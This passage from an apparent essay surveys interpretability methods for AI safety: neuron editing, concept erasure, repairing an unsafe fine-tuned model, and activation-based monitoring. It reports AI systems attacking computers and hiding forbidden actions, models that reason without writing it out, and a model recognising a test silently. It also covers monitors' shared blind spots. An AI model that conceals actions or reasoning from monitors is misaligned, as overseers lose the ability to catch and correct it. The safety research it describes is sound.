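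The method's main drawback is that developers have to plan ahead. They must choose the capability and label much of the relevant text before or during pretraining, so the method can't repair an existing model. The reserved neurons take up space, and restricting the updates makes training less efficient. Some knowledge also belongs to more than one subject. Removing biology might also remove useful medical knowledge, and the remaining neurons might still learn some of the same biology from chemistry texts. Deception would be even harder to isolate, because nobody could label every text from which a model might learn it.

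### Hopes for direct repair

Neuron edits look more promising if developers can read the neurons a model already has, because a repair would then need no special training. Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running many of the experiments, instead of first training a second model to untangle the network. If a few readable circuits cause a fault, a developer could find them, change them and predict the side effects.

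Cammarata's work on image models offers some support. Versions of one network across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts. One might respond to many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for particular cars. If language models follow the same pattern, larger models will allow more precise repairs. Each repair may also require changing more neurons, since inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons needed per token rises with model size.

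Some existing edits are fairly precise. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes PISCES, a method that splits the vectors in MLP layers into interpretable features and removes only those tied to a chosen concept. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it reduced accuracy on the concept to as little as 7.7%. That was only modestly better than earlier methods, but it also improved specificity by up to 31% and robustness by up to 38%. These are best-case figures, and the unlearning results are a reason to give the low accuracy less weight than the robustness gain.

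PISCES depends on a second model to find the features, so it is only partly the direct repair that Cammarata has in mind. Shone and Dunlap repaired single facts using the model's own neurons, and 凤凰网 reports that for 15 of 18 test facts, removal required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When the researchers altered the neurons that help the model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead. That answer makes sense if the model still had the information that the author was a famous Latin American writer. But a developer who wanted the model to say "I don't know" would have caused it to give a false answer in place of a true one.

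*Function vectors as a model diffing tool* describes a small attempt to repair a model that bad fine-tuning had made unsafe on medical questions. A search of 1,008 units identified 17 attention heads to edit. On 36 questions kept for testing, the unsafe model gave three safe answers and a clean model gave 30. Copying activations from a donor model into the 17 heads raised the unsafe model's count to 27. Accuracy on a set of easy science questions stayed at 100%.

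This is a good result for so few components, although 36 questions is a small test. Copying the activations also requires running a healthy model on every prompt, and a developer who has one could use it instead, so the experiment is more useful for locating the fault than for repairing it. A simpler repair, removing a direction from the unsafe model, raised the number of safe answers only from one to six out of 15, and five answers were still unsafe. Including a few good examples in the prompt worked better than every activation method except copying, but it left nine unsafe answers, compared with one for copying.

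### From full understanding to monitoring

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand models completely by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Its main aims are now to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour.

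A model's output and written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads activations could detect some of what no longer appears in the text.

The other reason is a series of real incidents in which AI systems attacked people's computers or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes these incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The last two are alignment problems, and neither has an obvious group of neurons to switch off. Persisting with a task is usually useful, so an investigator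 first has to find out what made the model persist in the harmful case.

Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) described the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by results. These changes are evidence of what two leading teams expect to be useful soon. They are weaker evidence against direct repair, because both came before or around the time of the latest neuron results, and a method can be promising but too slow for this year's problems.

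Tools for diagnosis are already in use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have carried much of its information. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so.

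The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent description could still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. Steering is well suited to such checks. If a description suggests that a model is treating a conversation as a test, researchers can suppress the corresponding activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

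Developers can also use neurons to monitor a model without altering them. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) used the activations of safety neurons to predict whether a reply would be harmful before the model had written it. A company could stop the reply or send it to a person for review. If training changes which neurons are relevant, the company has to rebuild the detector, but the outdated detector doesn't damage the model.

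Monitors also combine more easily than edits do. Two monitors that each miss 20% of harmful replies together miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but still miss 20% if they fail on the same replies. Developers therefore need to look for failures that monitors share. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a benchmark for this, SLEIGHT-Bench, made up of transcripts that leading monitoring systems tend to miss.
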